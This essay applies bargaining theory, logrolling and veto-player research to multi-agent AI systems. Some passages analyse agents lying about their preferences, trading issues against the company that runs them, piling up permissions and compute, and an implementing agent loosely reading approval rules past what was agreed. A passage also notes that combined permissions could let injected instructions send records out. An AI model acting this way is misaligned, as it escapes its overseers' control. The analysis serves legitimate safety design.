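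### Weighted sums and the Nash bargaining solution

A designer might want a composite system to act like a single agent with one utility function. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that this function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities if two conditions hold. First, each member and the group choose between uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Second, the group prefers one prospect to another whenever it is better for some member and worse for none, and is indifferent whenever every member is.

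*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example with fruit to show why individual utilities are added together. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they want, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want in either lottery, so the group must value the lotteries equally. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, the value of satisfying both people must therefore equal the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone.

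Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights or determine whether deals are moderate or one-sided. With linear utilities, maximising the weighted sum gives each issue entirely to one side, unless the two sides' weighted values for it are equal. With quadratic losses, maximising the sum sets each issue at a weighted average of the ideal points. Every efficient deal under linear utilities also maximises some weighted sum. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) extends this result to objects that go to groups whose members value them differently.

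Bargaining theory offers a way to choose among the efficient deals. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the available outcome with the largest product of gains:

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *u* is a member's utility from the deal and *d* is its utility from the default, so a member with a better default can expect a better deal. Nash derived the formula from three main requirements: the bargainers leave no mutual gain unused, bargainers in identical positions gain equally, and ruling out deals they would not have chosen does not change the result. Rescaling one member's utilities does not change the chosen deal either, so nobody has to compare utilities between members.

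For A and B, the formula selects the deals already described: 1, 0.5 and 0 with linear utilities, and 0.86, 0.50 and 0.14 with quadratic losses. Multiplying the gains favours deals in which both agents do well overall, but it does not favour the middle of each scale. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and value each separately. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Nash allowed them to draw lots for objects, but the best deal gives each object outright to one man.

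*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) applies the same idea to decisions that affect everyone, such as where a couple eats and which film they see. Bob may accept Italian food if he can choose the film. If the couple can split or randomise decisions, maximising the product of their utilities guarantees each of them at least half of what they would get by deciding everything alone. The linear deal, which gives A and B three-quarters each, is fair to both across the three issues but completely one-sided on two of them.

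Payments can remove the remaining compromise. The essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that if both sides have enough of a transferable resource, the Nash solution maximises the total surplus and splits it equally. A could take logging as well as testing and give B computing time that each values at 15 points. Both would still end up with 75 points, but all three issues would be settled at an extreme.

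Nash assumed that bargainers know each other's preferences. An agent that can hide its preferences may do better by lying about them. *Markets for Public Decision-making* (2018) cites a proof that when two agents with linear utilities divide goods, any procedure that always produces efficient deals and never rewards lying must give everything to one of them.

Suppose a program computes the Nash solution from the weights that A and B declare. If A declares 30, 30 and 40 while B is honest, the program gives A testing and logging and gives B access. Both get 60 by the declared weights, but A gets 90 by its real weights because it exaggerated its interest in the one issue it was going to lose. B can do the same by declaring 40, 30 and 30. If both exaggerate, the program gives testing to B and access to A, the issues they care about least. Each ends up with 25 by its real weights, half of what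 the default would have given it, so the deal is Pareto inferior to the default even though it is efficient by the declared weights.

### One cake and two agents

Richard Ngo, who proposes thinking of agents as coalitions of subagents, uses a cake example to argue against combining agents by a weighted sum of their utilities. Alice and Bob both value cake linearly, so their combined agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets the higher weight, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

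Critics replied that people with truly linear preferences would not mind such a deal. They would prefer an even chance of slightly more than twice as much cake to a certain half. If the combined agent gives each cake to whichever person it can supply with fewer resources, both may expect to gain. People who value each extra slice less than the one before would not have the problem, because maximising a weighted sum of their utilities divides the cake. Another critic argued that two merging AI systems would want an efficient deal, and that the efficient deals are those that maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss where several are tied. Ngo answered that these replies rely on idealised bargaining. Real agents can lie about their utilities or go back on a deal, and they can't foresee every decision they will face.

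The cake example does depend on linear utilities, as the critics say, but Ngo is right that deals between linear agents are fragile. In the bargain between A and B, logging is equivalent to the cake. With equal weights, the total is 150 points whether A wins logging, B wins it or they split it. Suppose that after the two agents merge, logging becomes worth 31 points to A instead of 30. Maximizing the weighted sum now gives A all of logging, which raises A from 75 to 91 and lowers B from 75 to 60. With quadratic losses, the same change would move logging from 0.50 to 0.51.

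The same caution applies to a reassuring result in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025). The paper proves that if a group only slightly violates Harsanyi's conditions, its utility function is close to some weighted sum of its members' utilities. But close utility functions can still lead to opposite choices when the options are nearly tied, and for linear agents such a choice may decide who gets everything.

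### Why an efficient deal does not overshoot

One-sided deals go no further than some member wanted. Efficient bargaining ensures this on each issue if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a member likes a setting less the further it is from the member's ideal point in either direction. Preferences must also be separable across issues, as in Casella and Palfrey's account of vote trading.

If three agents want logging set at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a deal that sets it at 0.8 is not efficient. Moving it back to 0.6 and changing nothing else would bring it closer to every agent's ideal point, so all three would prefer that. The same reasoning applies to settings below 0.2. It holds for any number of agents and issues, however fast losses grow with distance from the ideal point, so even all-or-nothing agents will not agree to a setting beyond the outermost ideal point as long as their preferences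 have a single peak.

Overshoot therefore requires at least one of the following:

- The deal is not efficient. Members may misjudge one another, or majority votes may decide the outcome. The agenda setter in the last section raised a budget to 120 although no agent wanted more than 100.
- A member's preferences have two peaks. An agent might want no encryption or full encryption, because partial encryption slows it down without protecting anything. It may then push for full encryption even if every agent's first choice is lower.
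- The issues interact. Agents that want little testing while the database is closed may all want much more once they have agreed to open it.
- The members can't move the issue back by itself, because it is part of a package or tied to some other setting.
- The quantity that matters is a total across several issues.

The limit on overshoot applies to each issue separately, so the total across issues can still overshoot. In the earlier example of system permissions, each agent wanted six different permissions and the two together took twelve. Each permission is a separate issue, which one agent wants to grant and the other wants to refuse, so granting it does not overshoot, but the total of twelve is more than the six either agent wanted. If each agent gains 3 points from each permission it wants and loses 1 from each of the others, taking all twelve is efficient. The limit therefore gives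 little protection against excessive spending, computing use or access to data when these build up from many small decisions. Researchers have also looked for overshoot in real coalitions in totals of this kind.

### A principal outside the bargain

The company that runs A and B wants 0.5 on every issue but takes no part in the bargaining. It also has 100 points of concern, spread equally over the three issues. The table shows how much each agent and the company lose under each deal, first with linear and then with quadratic losses.

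| Testing, logging, access | Each agent, linear | Company, linear | Each agent, quadratic | Company, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.86, 0.50, 0.14 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 8.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 25 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 16.7 |

The company's favourite deal is the agents' least favourite in the table, whichever kind of losses they have. Linear agents will settle on the deal in which the company loses 33.3 points, two-thirds of the maximum. If they can pay each other and also put logging at an extreme, the company loses all 50. The bargaining itself did not fail, since both agents followed their instructions and each did much better than at the default. A monitor that tracked only the average setting would miss the problem, because the average is 0.5 in all three rows.

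If losses are linear, including the company's losses in the weighted sum at the same weight as each agent's doesn't change the settlement. Moving testing from 0.5 to 1 reduces A's loss by 30 points and raises B's by 5 and the company's by about 17, so the total is still lower at the extreme. Keeping both testing and access at 0.5 would minimise the sum only if the company had at least 50 points of concern on each. If losses are quadratic, giving the company equal weight makes the settlement more moderate, moving testing from 0.86 to 0.74 and access from 0.14 to 0.26.

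The equal weighting is hard to defend. The agents' points reflect objectives that the company gave them to get good software. If the company wants 0.5 on every issue, the points that agents gain by moving away from 0.5 are worth nothing to it.

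## Have real coalitions gone further than any partner wanted?

A coalition deal can keep every issue within the range its members wanted and still produce a total far larger than any of them would have chosen. This may happen when each partner gets its own programme and they all share the bill. Political scientists have looked for this overshoot in public budgets, tariffs and empires. The arithmetic is sound, but the historical evidence is weaker than the fame of the best-known cases suggests.

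### Three programmes and one bill

Suppose three members share a budget and each has its own programme. A programme of *x* units is worth 12*x* − *x*² to the member it serves and nothing to the others. Each unit costs 6, split equally, so each member pays 2 for every unit anyone buys.

If each member sets the size of its own programme, it will expand it until the marginal value, 12 − 2*x*, falls to the 2 per unit that it pays, which happens when *x* is 5. If the members counted the full cost of 6 per unit, they would stop at 3.

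| Size of each programme | Total units | Value of own programme | Share of the bill | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 5 |

Everyone would be better off with the smaller programmes, so the larger ones are Pareto inferior. They also overshoot, because the group buys 15 units, while a member who decided everything alone would buy only 5, all for itself. Overshooting isn't necessarily a mistake, since the best total for the group as a whole is 9 units, but the 6 units beyond that do harm.

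An agreement to stop at 3 would be hard to keep. If one member breaks it and takes 5, its payoff rises from 9 to 13 and the others' payoffs fall to 5. A final vote on the whole budget would not help if the only alternative were no budget, because all three members prefer 5 to 0.

Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen published the general argument in 1981, in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*. In their model, legislators want projects for their own districts. The model assumes that each legislator decides how large her district's projects will be and that her colleagues go along with it (Chen and Malhotra 2007, *The Law of k/n*). Each of the *n* districts pays 1/*n* of the taxes for a project, so the more districts there are, the less each one pays towards its own projects and the more oversized the projects become. Political scientists call this the law of 1/*n*.

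| Members | Size of each programme | Best size for the group | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3 | 1.71 |

Legislatures can overspend even when their members don't defer to one another completely. *A Contribution to the Theory of Pork Barrel Spending* (Chari and Cole, 1995) models a legislature in which projects need a majority and legislators trade votes. A project's sponsor has to win over only half of the legislature, so it considers the costs to only half of the districts, and spending is still too high.

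### Do larger legislatures spend more?

Early studies mostly supported the law. Chen and Malhotra's review of them includes a study of American cities in which a 1% larger council was associated with 0.11% to 0.32% more spending per person. On Georgia's county commissions, each extra seat was associated with 4.2% to 8.5% more spending. In the American states, an extra seat in the upper chamber was associated with about $10 more per person, but extra seats in the lower chamber were associated with either no change or lower spending. Chen and Malhotra's explanation is that several lower-chamber districts usually lie inside one upper-chamber district, so a representative who wins a project for the area must share the benefit with the others. Their own data from the states fit this explanation.

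The causation behind these correlations could run the other way, since a large public sector may need more legislators to oversee it. *Does the Size of the Legislature Affect the Size of Government?* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2011) addresses this problem using laws in Finland and Sweden that tie the size of local councils to population. A Finnish municipality with 2,000 residents must have 17 councillors, and one with 2,001 must have 21. Larger councils turned out to spend less, perhaps because more councillors can keep a closer watch on officials who want bigger budgets.

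That result is poor evidence against the law of 1/*n* because, as Pettersson-Lidbom notes, these councillors represent the whole municipality and have no district of their own to favour. Still, how councillors are elected may matter less than who controls the budget. *Districting and Government Overspending* (Baqir, 2002) found that larger councils in the American cities it studied spent more even when councillors represented the whole city, but the link disappeared where the executive was strong.

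Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, combined thirty studies and found no robust effect in either direction. All four studies in their sample that used population thresholds like Finland's found that larger legislatures spend less. But other studies using such thresholds found the opposite. *Government Spending and Legislative Organization* found that larger councils spent more across 2,056 Bavarian municipalities over 21 years. Schneider and Veras (2023), in *Do bigger legislatures lead to bigger government?*, report the same for Brazil. François, Jaaidane and Larribeau (2025), in *Legislature Size does Matter for Public Spending*, found the same in France, where the smallest municipalities cut their councils from nine members to seven in 2014.

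The conflict is not very surprising, because the theory is about members who each control a programme and pay a small share of its cost, and the number of seats measures this only crudely. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their study, Freire and colleagues show that the law holds only under particular assumptions about costs and can reverse. Higher spending can also be worth the money. According to *Legislature size and welfare*, by Mignozzetti, Cepaluni and Freire, adding a councillor in Brazil reduced infant mortality and raised primary school enrolment.

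### Governments of several parties

Parties in a coalition government may fit the model better than individual legislators do, since each party often runs the ministries its supporters care about most. In *Short versus Long Coalitions*, Bawn and Rosenbluth (2006) asked whether governing for the same groups in society costs more when several parties represent them than when one party does.

In their example, society has five groups, and three of them are in government. The benefit of a programme equals its size, the cost equals the square of its size, and all five groups share the cost equally. A single party that represents all three groups considers what each programme costs the other two, so it sets each programme at 5/6, for a total cost of about 2. If each group has its own party, and each party controls its own group's programme, the programmes grow to 5/2 and the total cost to almost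 19. With two parties, one of which represents two groups, the total cost is about 9.

An earlier draft, *Coalition Parties versus Coalitions of Parties* (2002), uses six groups and works out how each of them fares.

| | Group in government | Group outside government |
|---|---|---|
| One party represents the three governing groups | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each governing group has its own party | −1.5 | −4.5 |

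With no programmes, every group would be at 0. The three governing parties therefore leave their own supporters worse off than if the government had done nothing. They would reject the combined programme if they had to vote on it as one package, but in this model each party decides only its own part.

Bawn and Rosenbluth tested the prediction on 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 1998, where government spending averaged 45.8% of GDP. In their preferred estimates, each additional party in government raised the next year's spending by 0.28 to 0.47 percentage points of GDP, after controlling for the previous year's spending, ideology and economic conditions. Because spending persists from year to year, the effect builds up. The same equations imply an eventual increase of 2.3 to 3.5 points if the extra party stayed in government indefinitely. The number of parties in the legislature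 had no detectable effect after controlling for the number in government.

Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) cite several other studies that found the same pattern, including work by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini that attributes higher spending under proportional representation to more frequent coalitions. But Blais, Kim and Foucault also point out that partners who disagree about where to spend can veto one another's increases, which may hold spending down when public finances are stable.

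The effect also depends on how governments write budgets. Bawn and Rosenbluth found larger effects when they compared each country only with itself over time. They suggest that countries used to broad coalitions have learned to limit the problem, for instance by agreeing on detailed spending targets in advance or giving the finance minister more power. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg tested this idea in 2013 and found that suitable budget rules can largely prevent coalitions from spending more.

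None of this establishes that coalitions spend more than any partner wants. Showing that would require knowing how much each party would have spent governing alone, which Bawn and Rosenbluth did not measure. Their model also leaves out parties whose main aim is a small public sector. There is good evidence that adding parties to a government tends to raise spending, but the increase could reflect overshoot or larger coalitions serving more people who wanted something from the government.

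### The tariff of 1930

The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act is the textbook example of logrolling that went too far. In 1929, President Herbert Hoover asked Congress to raise duties on farm imports and make limited changes for industry. Congress worked on the bill for more than a year and raised hundreds of duties, increasing the average duty on taxed imports by between 15% and 20%.

E. E. Schattschneider studied the congressional hearings in *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935) and found that industries asked for duties on their own products and seldom opposed the duties that others wanted, even when these would raise their own costs. He called this "reciprocal noninterference". It closely resembles the deference between legislators in the law of 1/*n*. Leather goods show how the duties accumulated. Hides, leather and shoes had all been duty-free. Once ranchers got a duty on hides, tanners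 and shoemakers had a stronger case for protection too, and the act taxed all three.

However, the final Senate vote, 44 to 42, mostly followed party lines. Colleen Callahan, Judith McDonald and Anthony O'Brien argued in 1994 that party mattered more than vote trading. The Republicans had promised protection in the 1928 election, and a majority that already wanted higher tariffs did not need a logroll to pass them.

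Douglas Irwin and Randall Kroszner replied in 1996 that the final party-line vote obscured a good deal of earlier vote trading. In Senate votes on the duties for particular goods, they found that senators favoured producers in their own states. They also identified coalitions of senators from states with unrelated industries who supported one another's duties, and these coalitions raised rates.

Irwin and Kroszner make a convincing case that logrolling happened and that it mattered. It is less clear whether the act went further than its supporters wanted, because some had pushed for still higher duties. One was Senator Joseph Grundy of Pennsylvania, a textile manufacturer who had spent years lobbying for protection. The act probably did go too far for any industry that wanted protection for itself and cheap supplies from everyone else.

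The economic damage is easy to exaggerate too. In 1998, Irwin estimated that the act by itself reduced imports by 4% to 8%, a small part of the collapse in trade that followed. But the tariff as a whole provoked other countries to retaliate, with Canada among the first, and no industry had to consider that when it asked for its own duty.

### Myths of Empire

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder makes the most ambitious argument about logrolling and overshoot, and hostile reactions from abroad are central to it. He asks why industrial great powers have so often expanded until they made themselves less secure. His extreme cases are Germany and Japan, which he compares with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

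Snyder starts with groups that benefit from expansion, such as colonial traders, arms manufacturers, armies, navies and industries that want protection from imports. Each gains a lot from its own project, while taxpayers and conscripts bear most of the burden. No group is strong enough to run the state alone, so they logroll.

The coalition then has to justify the total to the public, and sometimes to itself. According to Snyder, it does this by claiming that the country can be safe only if it expands. He calls this the central myth of empire and divides the arguments for it into three kinds:

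- Gains and losses accumulate. Each conquest makes the state stronger, and losing even a remote outpost could bring down the whole empire.
- Attackers have the advantage, so it is better to strike early.
- Threats make other states back down. The enemy is at once a mortal danger and too weak or timid to resist.

Britain in 1898 is an example of the first kind. British leaders feared that a handful of French explorers at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, might dam the river and ruin Egypt. They thought Egypt might then revolt, and that Britain might lose the Suez Canal, then India, and finally its whole economy. Snyder says no step in this reasoning stands up to scrutiny, but it helped bring Britain and France to the brink of war.

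Overshoot occurs because each policy provokes a different opponent. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, summarises the argument about the groups as "none of them really want a war". Their combined demands are more belligerent than any of them intended. Enemies add up across issues, like the total bill in the shared-cost example, but the result can be far more dangerous. A state that can defeat any one of three rivals may have no chance against all three together.

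Before the First World War, the German navy and the steel industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The landowners of eastern Germany, who had little use for a fleet, wanted high duties on imported grain, which hurt Russia. The army planned to win any war by attacking France first, through Belgium, which made a war in the east harder to contain. The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 and the tariff of 1902 gave the main partners what they wanted. By 1907, Britain, France and Russia had settled their differences and stood together against Germany.

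Snyder traces the strength of these groups to Germany's late and rapid industrialisation. In a passage reproduced in *Quote of the day* (2013), he describes how banks financed heavy industry and cartels organised it, and how owners could not easily move their investments into anything else. Mass political movements also appeared before Germany had gone through a liberal transformation. Power was therefore concentrated in a few groups with fixed interests, and the people who paid for their policies had little control over them.

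In Japan, the main partners were the army and the navy. The army wanted an empire in Manchuria and northern China and prepared to fight the Soviet Union. The navy wanted to expand south towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and used the threat from the United States to justify its budget. In August 1936, leading ministers approved a statement of national policy that endorsed both aims. Japan was at war with China from 1937 and attacked the United States and the British Empire in 1941. Each advance was supposed to make Japan self-sufficient, but Snyder points out that none did.

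Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, who helped start the occupation of Manchuria, combined the myths. He thought war with the United States was inevitable because Americans were rapacious, yet he counted on them to stand by while Japan conquered the resources it needed to fight them. In 1937, he opposed widening the war in China and lost the argument. This reversal fits Snyder's account. He argues that leaders often came to believe their own justifications, and that even the elites who had promoted expansion could no longer stop it.

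### Why some empires pulled back

Every great power in Snyder's study believed some of the myths, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were better at learning from the reactions they provoked. He attributes the difference to who held power at home.

Britain industrialised early and gradually. Its investors could move their money more easily, its economic interests were less concentrated, and a growing electorate could punish governments for expensive failures. In 1880, for example, voters removed Benjamin Disraeli's government after William Gladstone campaigned against its wars in Afghanistan and southern Africa. Snyder argues that logrolling also occurred in the United States, where politicians who put Europe first and those who put Asia first agreed on a Cold War policy that committed the country in both places. But voters and rival politicians could challenge the policy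 when its costs became clear, as they did over Vietnam.

The Soviet Union pulled back even without democratic elections to pressure its leaders. Snyder attributes this to its leadership being more unified than Germany's or Japan's. Leaders responsible for the whole state have a reason to consider harm to all of it, while the head of a navy has a reason to consider only harm to the navy. A single dictator with extreme aims can still be disastrous, because nobody is in a position to restrain him.

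### Objections to Snyder

Historians have disputed the claim at the center of the German case, that landowners accepted the fleet in exchange for grain duties. The claim goes back to Eckart Kehr's work around 1930. Geoff Eley argued in 1974 that Kehr had linked the fleet and the duties too closely. The alliance between industry and landowners in 1897 and 1898 was mainly about economic protection, and the first navy law depended on votes from the Catholic Centre Party. If Eley is right, the navy and the landowners each got what they wanted, but not necessarily by trading support with each other.

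Niall Ferguson pointed out in 1994 that Germany spent a smaller share of its national income on defence in 1913 than France or Russia did, partly because its political system made it hard to raise taxes. This is the opposite of what a simple shared-cost model predicts for Germany's military budget, but it doesn't refute the claim that Germany made too many enemies.

Many of Snyder's critics are realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the pressures that states put on one another. Fareed Zakaria objected in 1992 that Snyder treats restraint as the normal response to international pressure and so looks for domestic causes whenever a state expands. Dale Copeland argued in 2000 that German leaders risked war in 1914 because they feared Russia's growing power. John Mearsheimer argued in 2001 that expansion has often paid off, and that by 1941 Japan's leaders had only terrible options because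 the United States had cut off their oil. Snyder's answer to such arguments is that aggression usually unites a state's opponents, so realism ought to predict more caution. According to Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of graduate students' notes, he also claims that states more often expand too much than too little. The notes include a reasonable question about how he could test that.

States have sometimes expanded because subordinates disobeyed, which doesn't require anyone to trade anything. In 1931, Ishiwara and other officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext for conquest, without orders from Tokyo. The government then accepted what they had done. *Inadvertent Expansion* treats such cases as a general pattern and has chapters on Japan and Germany.

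Germany's most extreme expansion, under the Nazis, is also a poor example. Snyder argues that older myths of empire survived to influence Nazi policy, but Adolf Hitler was a dictator who wanted a vast war of conquest, so the result was no more extreme than he wanted.

Japan between 1936 and 1941 is the best of Snyder's examples. The army and the navy had separate aims, each could block the other, and the policy of 1936 endorsed both sets of aims. Even there, logrolling explains why Japan took on so many commitments better than it explains why Japan went to war when it did. For Germany, there is stronger evidence that separate policies added up to disaster than that a bargain held them together. Whether there was a bargain matters less for the question of overshoot, because the combined policies can go too far even if each group simply leaves the others alone.

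### Which features could an AI system share?

In budgets, tariffs and Snyder's empires, members largely control their own programmes and pay only part of the cost. The total grows because nobody who could limit it has enough reason to. A composite AI system could easily be built this way. Suppose a coding agent, a reviewing agent and a monitoring agent can each ask the same company for computing time, tools and data access, with only a brief justification for each request. Every request may look reasonable to whoever approves it, while the total keeps growing.

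The agents might have even less reason for restraint than legislators, who represent taxpayers. If the company pays the full cost and the agents' objectives don't include that cost, each agent in the shared-cost example will expand its programme to 6 units, the point at which another unit would be worth nothing to it. The three programmes are then worth 108 in total and cost 108, leaving no net benefit.

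Snyder's cases also suggest that policies that are fairly safe separately may cause harm in combination. One agent may need access to customers' private records, another may need to read messages from strangers, and a third may need to send data over the internet. Together, these permissions could let a stranger get the records sent out by putting instructions in a message. Reviewers who consider each permission alone will miss this danger, just as the German navy could assess the danger from Britain without considering how grain duties affected relations with Russia.

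Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Agents can leave justifications in a shared memory, where other agents may later read them as established facts, but this is a much weaker influence than an ideology that shapes a country's politics for decades. A company also has powers over its agents that no one had over the German coalition. It can set a fixed limit on the total, like the overnight computing budget in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. The agents may still compete wastefully for their shares, but the total can't exceed the limit. The company can also withdraw a permission much more easily than a state can win back its neighbours' trust, if someone notices the combined effect before it does any damage.

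## Do vetoes prevent extreme outcomes?

In a coalition where nobody can stop anybody else's programme, giving every member a veto lets each one block changes that would harm it. But vetoes don't always prevent extreme outcomes. They also keep the default outcome in place when members don't agree, even if that default is extreme, and members can trade away their vetoes just as they trade votes.

### What vetoes keep in place

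The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced his theory of veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He asks whose consent a policy change requires, rather than whether a country has a presidential or parliamentary system. He predicts that policy will change less when there are more veto players, when they disagree more, and when each is more united internally.

In the theory, the winset of a default contains every outcome that all the veto players prefer to it. The unanimity core contains every outcome whose winset is empty, so if the default is in the core, no change can get every veto player's consent.

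Suppose three agents must settle how much a system may do without asking a person, on a scale from 0 (always ask) to 10 (never ask). Their ideal points are 3, 5 and 8. Each agent prefers settings closer to its ideal point and can veto any change. If the default is 6, the agents at 3 and 5 veto any increase and the agent at 8 vetoes any decrease, so the setting stays at 6. Any default from 3 to 8 stays in place for the same reason, and this range is called the unanimity core.

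If the default is 10, all three agents want a lower setting. The agent at 8 is 2 away from the default, so it accepts anything between 6 and 10. The other two also accept all of those settings, so the winset runs from 6 to 10. The result then depends on which agent sets the agenda by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent at 3 would propose a setting just above 6, the lowest that the agent at 8 will accept. The agent at 8 would propose 8.

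| Default | Settings all three prefer | Agent at 3 proposes | Agent at 5 proposes | Agent at 8 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 1 and 5 | 3 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 6 | none | no change | no change | no change |
| 8 | none | no change | no change | no change |
| 10 | between 6 and 10 | about 6 | about 6 | 8 |

Vetoes therefore protect an extreme default as well as a moderate one. With a default of 8, two of the three agents want a lower setting and can't get it. Under majority rule they would outvote the third, and if every agent could make proposals, the setting would move to 5 from any starting point. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses the same reasoning to warn against praising or blaming stability in general, since whether stability is good depends on whether one likes the status quo.

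The veto of the agent at 5 makes no difference in this example. Any change that suits both outer agents also suits it, so the winsets would be the same without it. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". A designer who adds a moderate reviewer between two others may therefore gain no protection, at least when there is only one issue.

Vetoes also protect only the members who hold them. Suppose the company that runs the system wants a setting of 1 and has made that the default, but has no veto. All three agents want more freedom than that. If the agent at 8 makes the offer, the setting rises to about 5, and the three vetoes don't stop it. If the company had a veto too, the core would run from 1 to 8 and the default would stay at 1.

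### Changing the default without a vote

Vetoes can give a lot of freedom to whoever applies the members' decisions. Suppose the official setting is 6, but a fourth agent decides which actions need approval under the rules. If it interprets the rules loosely, the system may in practice operate at 7.5. The agents at 3 and 5 would like to correct this, but the agent at 8 prefers 7.5 to 6 and can veto the correction, so the system stays at a more extreme setting that no one agreed to.

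Tsebelis makes this argument about courts and government officials. If a court's interpretation of a law falls inside the unanimity core, the legislators cannot all agree to overrule it. He cites a study in which Nicos Alivizatos found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players. He also points to the European Court of Justice, which advanced European integration while new legislation needed the consent of every government. The court's role declined after governments adopted qualified majority voting in the mid-1980s.

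A list of the agents who must approve a change therefore doesn't fully describe who has power over the result in an AI system. An agent that carries out instructions, summarises them for others or decides which cases they cover may be able to change what the system does by default, and the other agents' vetoes may then make that change hard to reverse.

### How veto players agree on one-sided packages

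Tsebelis's predictions about stability assume that members give each issue equal weight, measure outcomes by straight-line distance from their ideal points, and make no side payments. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that without these assumptions, even many veto players could easily agree on a change if they cared about different issues.

The deal between the coding agent and the reviewing agent in the first section shows the difference. With equal weights and straight-line distance, each agent would be about 7.1 from the default of 5 and 5, and 10 from the logroll at 10 and 0, so both would veto the logroll. With their actual weights, the logroll halved each agent's loss.

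The three agents at 3, 5 and 8 can make a similar deal. Suppose they must decide separately how freely the system may change code, spend money and write to customers. Each agent has the same ideal point on all three issues, and the default on each issue is 6. An agent's loss on an issue is proportional to the distance from its ideal point, with a weight of 6 on the issue it cares about most and 1 on the other two. The agent at 3 cares most about code, the agent at 5 about spending, and the agent at 8 about messages to customers.

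| Agent | Loss at the default (6, 6, 6) | Loss under the package (3, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal point 3, cares most about code | 24 | 7 |
| Ideal point 5, cares most about spending | 8 | 5 |
| Ideal point 8, cares most about messages | 16 | 8 |

If the three changes came up separately, each would draw at least one veto. All three agents accept them as a package, even though it settles every issue at one agent's ideal point. The system can now write to customers with very little human approval, which two of the three agents would have preferred to avoid.

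Packages also change the role of the agent in the middle. Suppose there is no spending decision and the agent at 5 cares equally about code and messages, with a weight of 2 on each. The outer agents, with weights of 3 and 1, would agree to set code at 3 and messages at 8. The middle agent would refuse because this would raise its loss from 4 to 10. It would accept settings of 5 and 6.9, which both outer agents also prefer to the default. Its veto had no effect on a single issue, but here it prevents a much more one-sided trade, though only while the others have nothing to offer it. Once spending is also up for negotiation, they can win its consent by offering concessions there.

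### When nobody wants to give way first

Requiring unanimity prevents some of the harm members can do to one another by trading votes. In the committee that Riker and Brams designed, two members could make deals that pushed the third down to −8. If every proposal needs all three votes, no pair can pass anything the third opposes.

But Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that unanimity also produces a paradox, in which trades that would benefit the whole group may hurt the members who make them, while the member who stays out gains.

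For example, in the same committee, each of the six proposals has two supporters and one opponent, so under unanimity all six fail and everyone gets 0. If all six passed, each of the three members would get 2. That would require each opponent to give way on the proposals it dislikes, which members might try to arrange in pairs. Each row of the table shows the result if only the listed proposals pass.

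| Proposals that pass | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y, because members 2 and 3 give way | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| W and Z, because members 1 and 2 give way | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| T and V, because members 1 and 3 give way | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If any two members traded, each would lose 2 and the third would gain 6, so every member does best when the other two trade and it does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each has a reason to hold back.

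Under majority rule, the members traded their way down from 2 to 0, while under unanimity they start at 0 and can't reach 2 by trading in pairs. A single vote on the whole package would solve the problem in both cases.

Uslaner and Davis expected real legislators to learn to escape the trap when trading could benefit them all. They also noted that reaching an agreement takes more effort as the number of members grows, and that this is a more serious problem under unanimity than under majority rule. A group of agents with vetoes may therefore be stuck with a bad default either because they disagree about what should replace it or because they all want to replace it but can't organise an agreement.

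### What governments have done

Tsebelis tested his theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using 75 significant labour laws that 15 Western European countries introduced between 1981 and 1991. Governments passed fewer of these laws when their parties were further apart ideologically.

The effect was small. Ganghof notes that the most divided government passed, on average, only about one law fewer than a single-party government. The result would not have been statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Ganghof also doubts that a party's position on a general left-right scale is a good measure of what it wants from a particular labour law.

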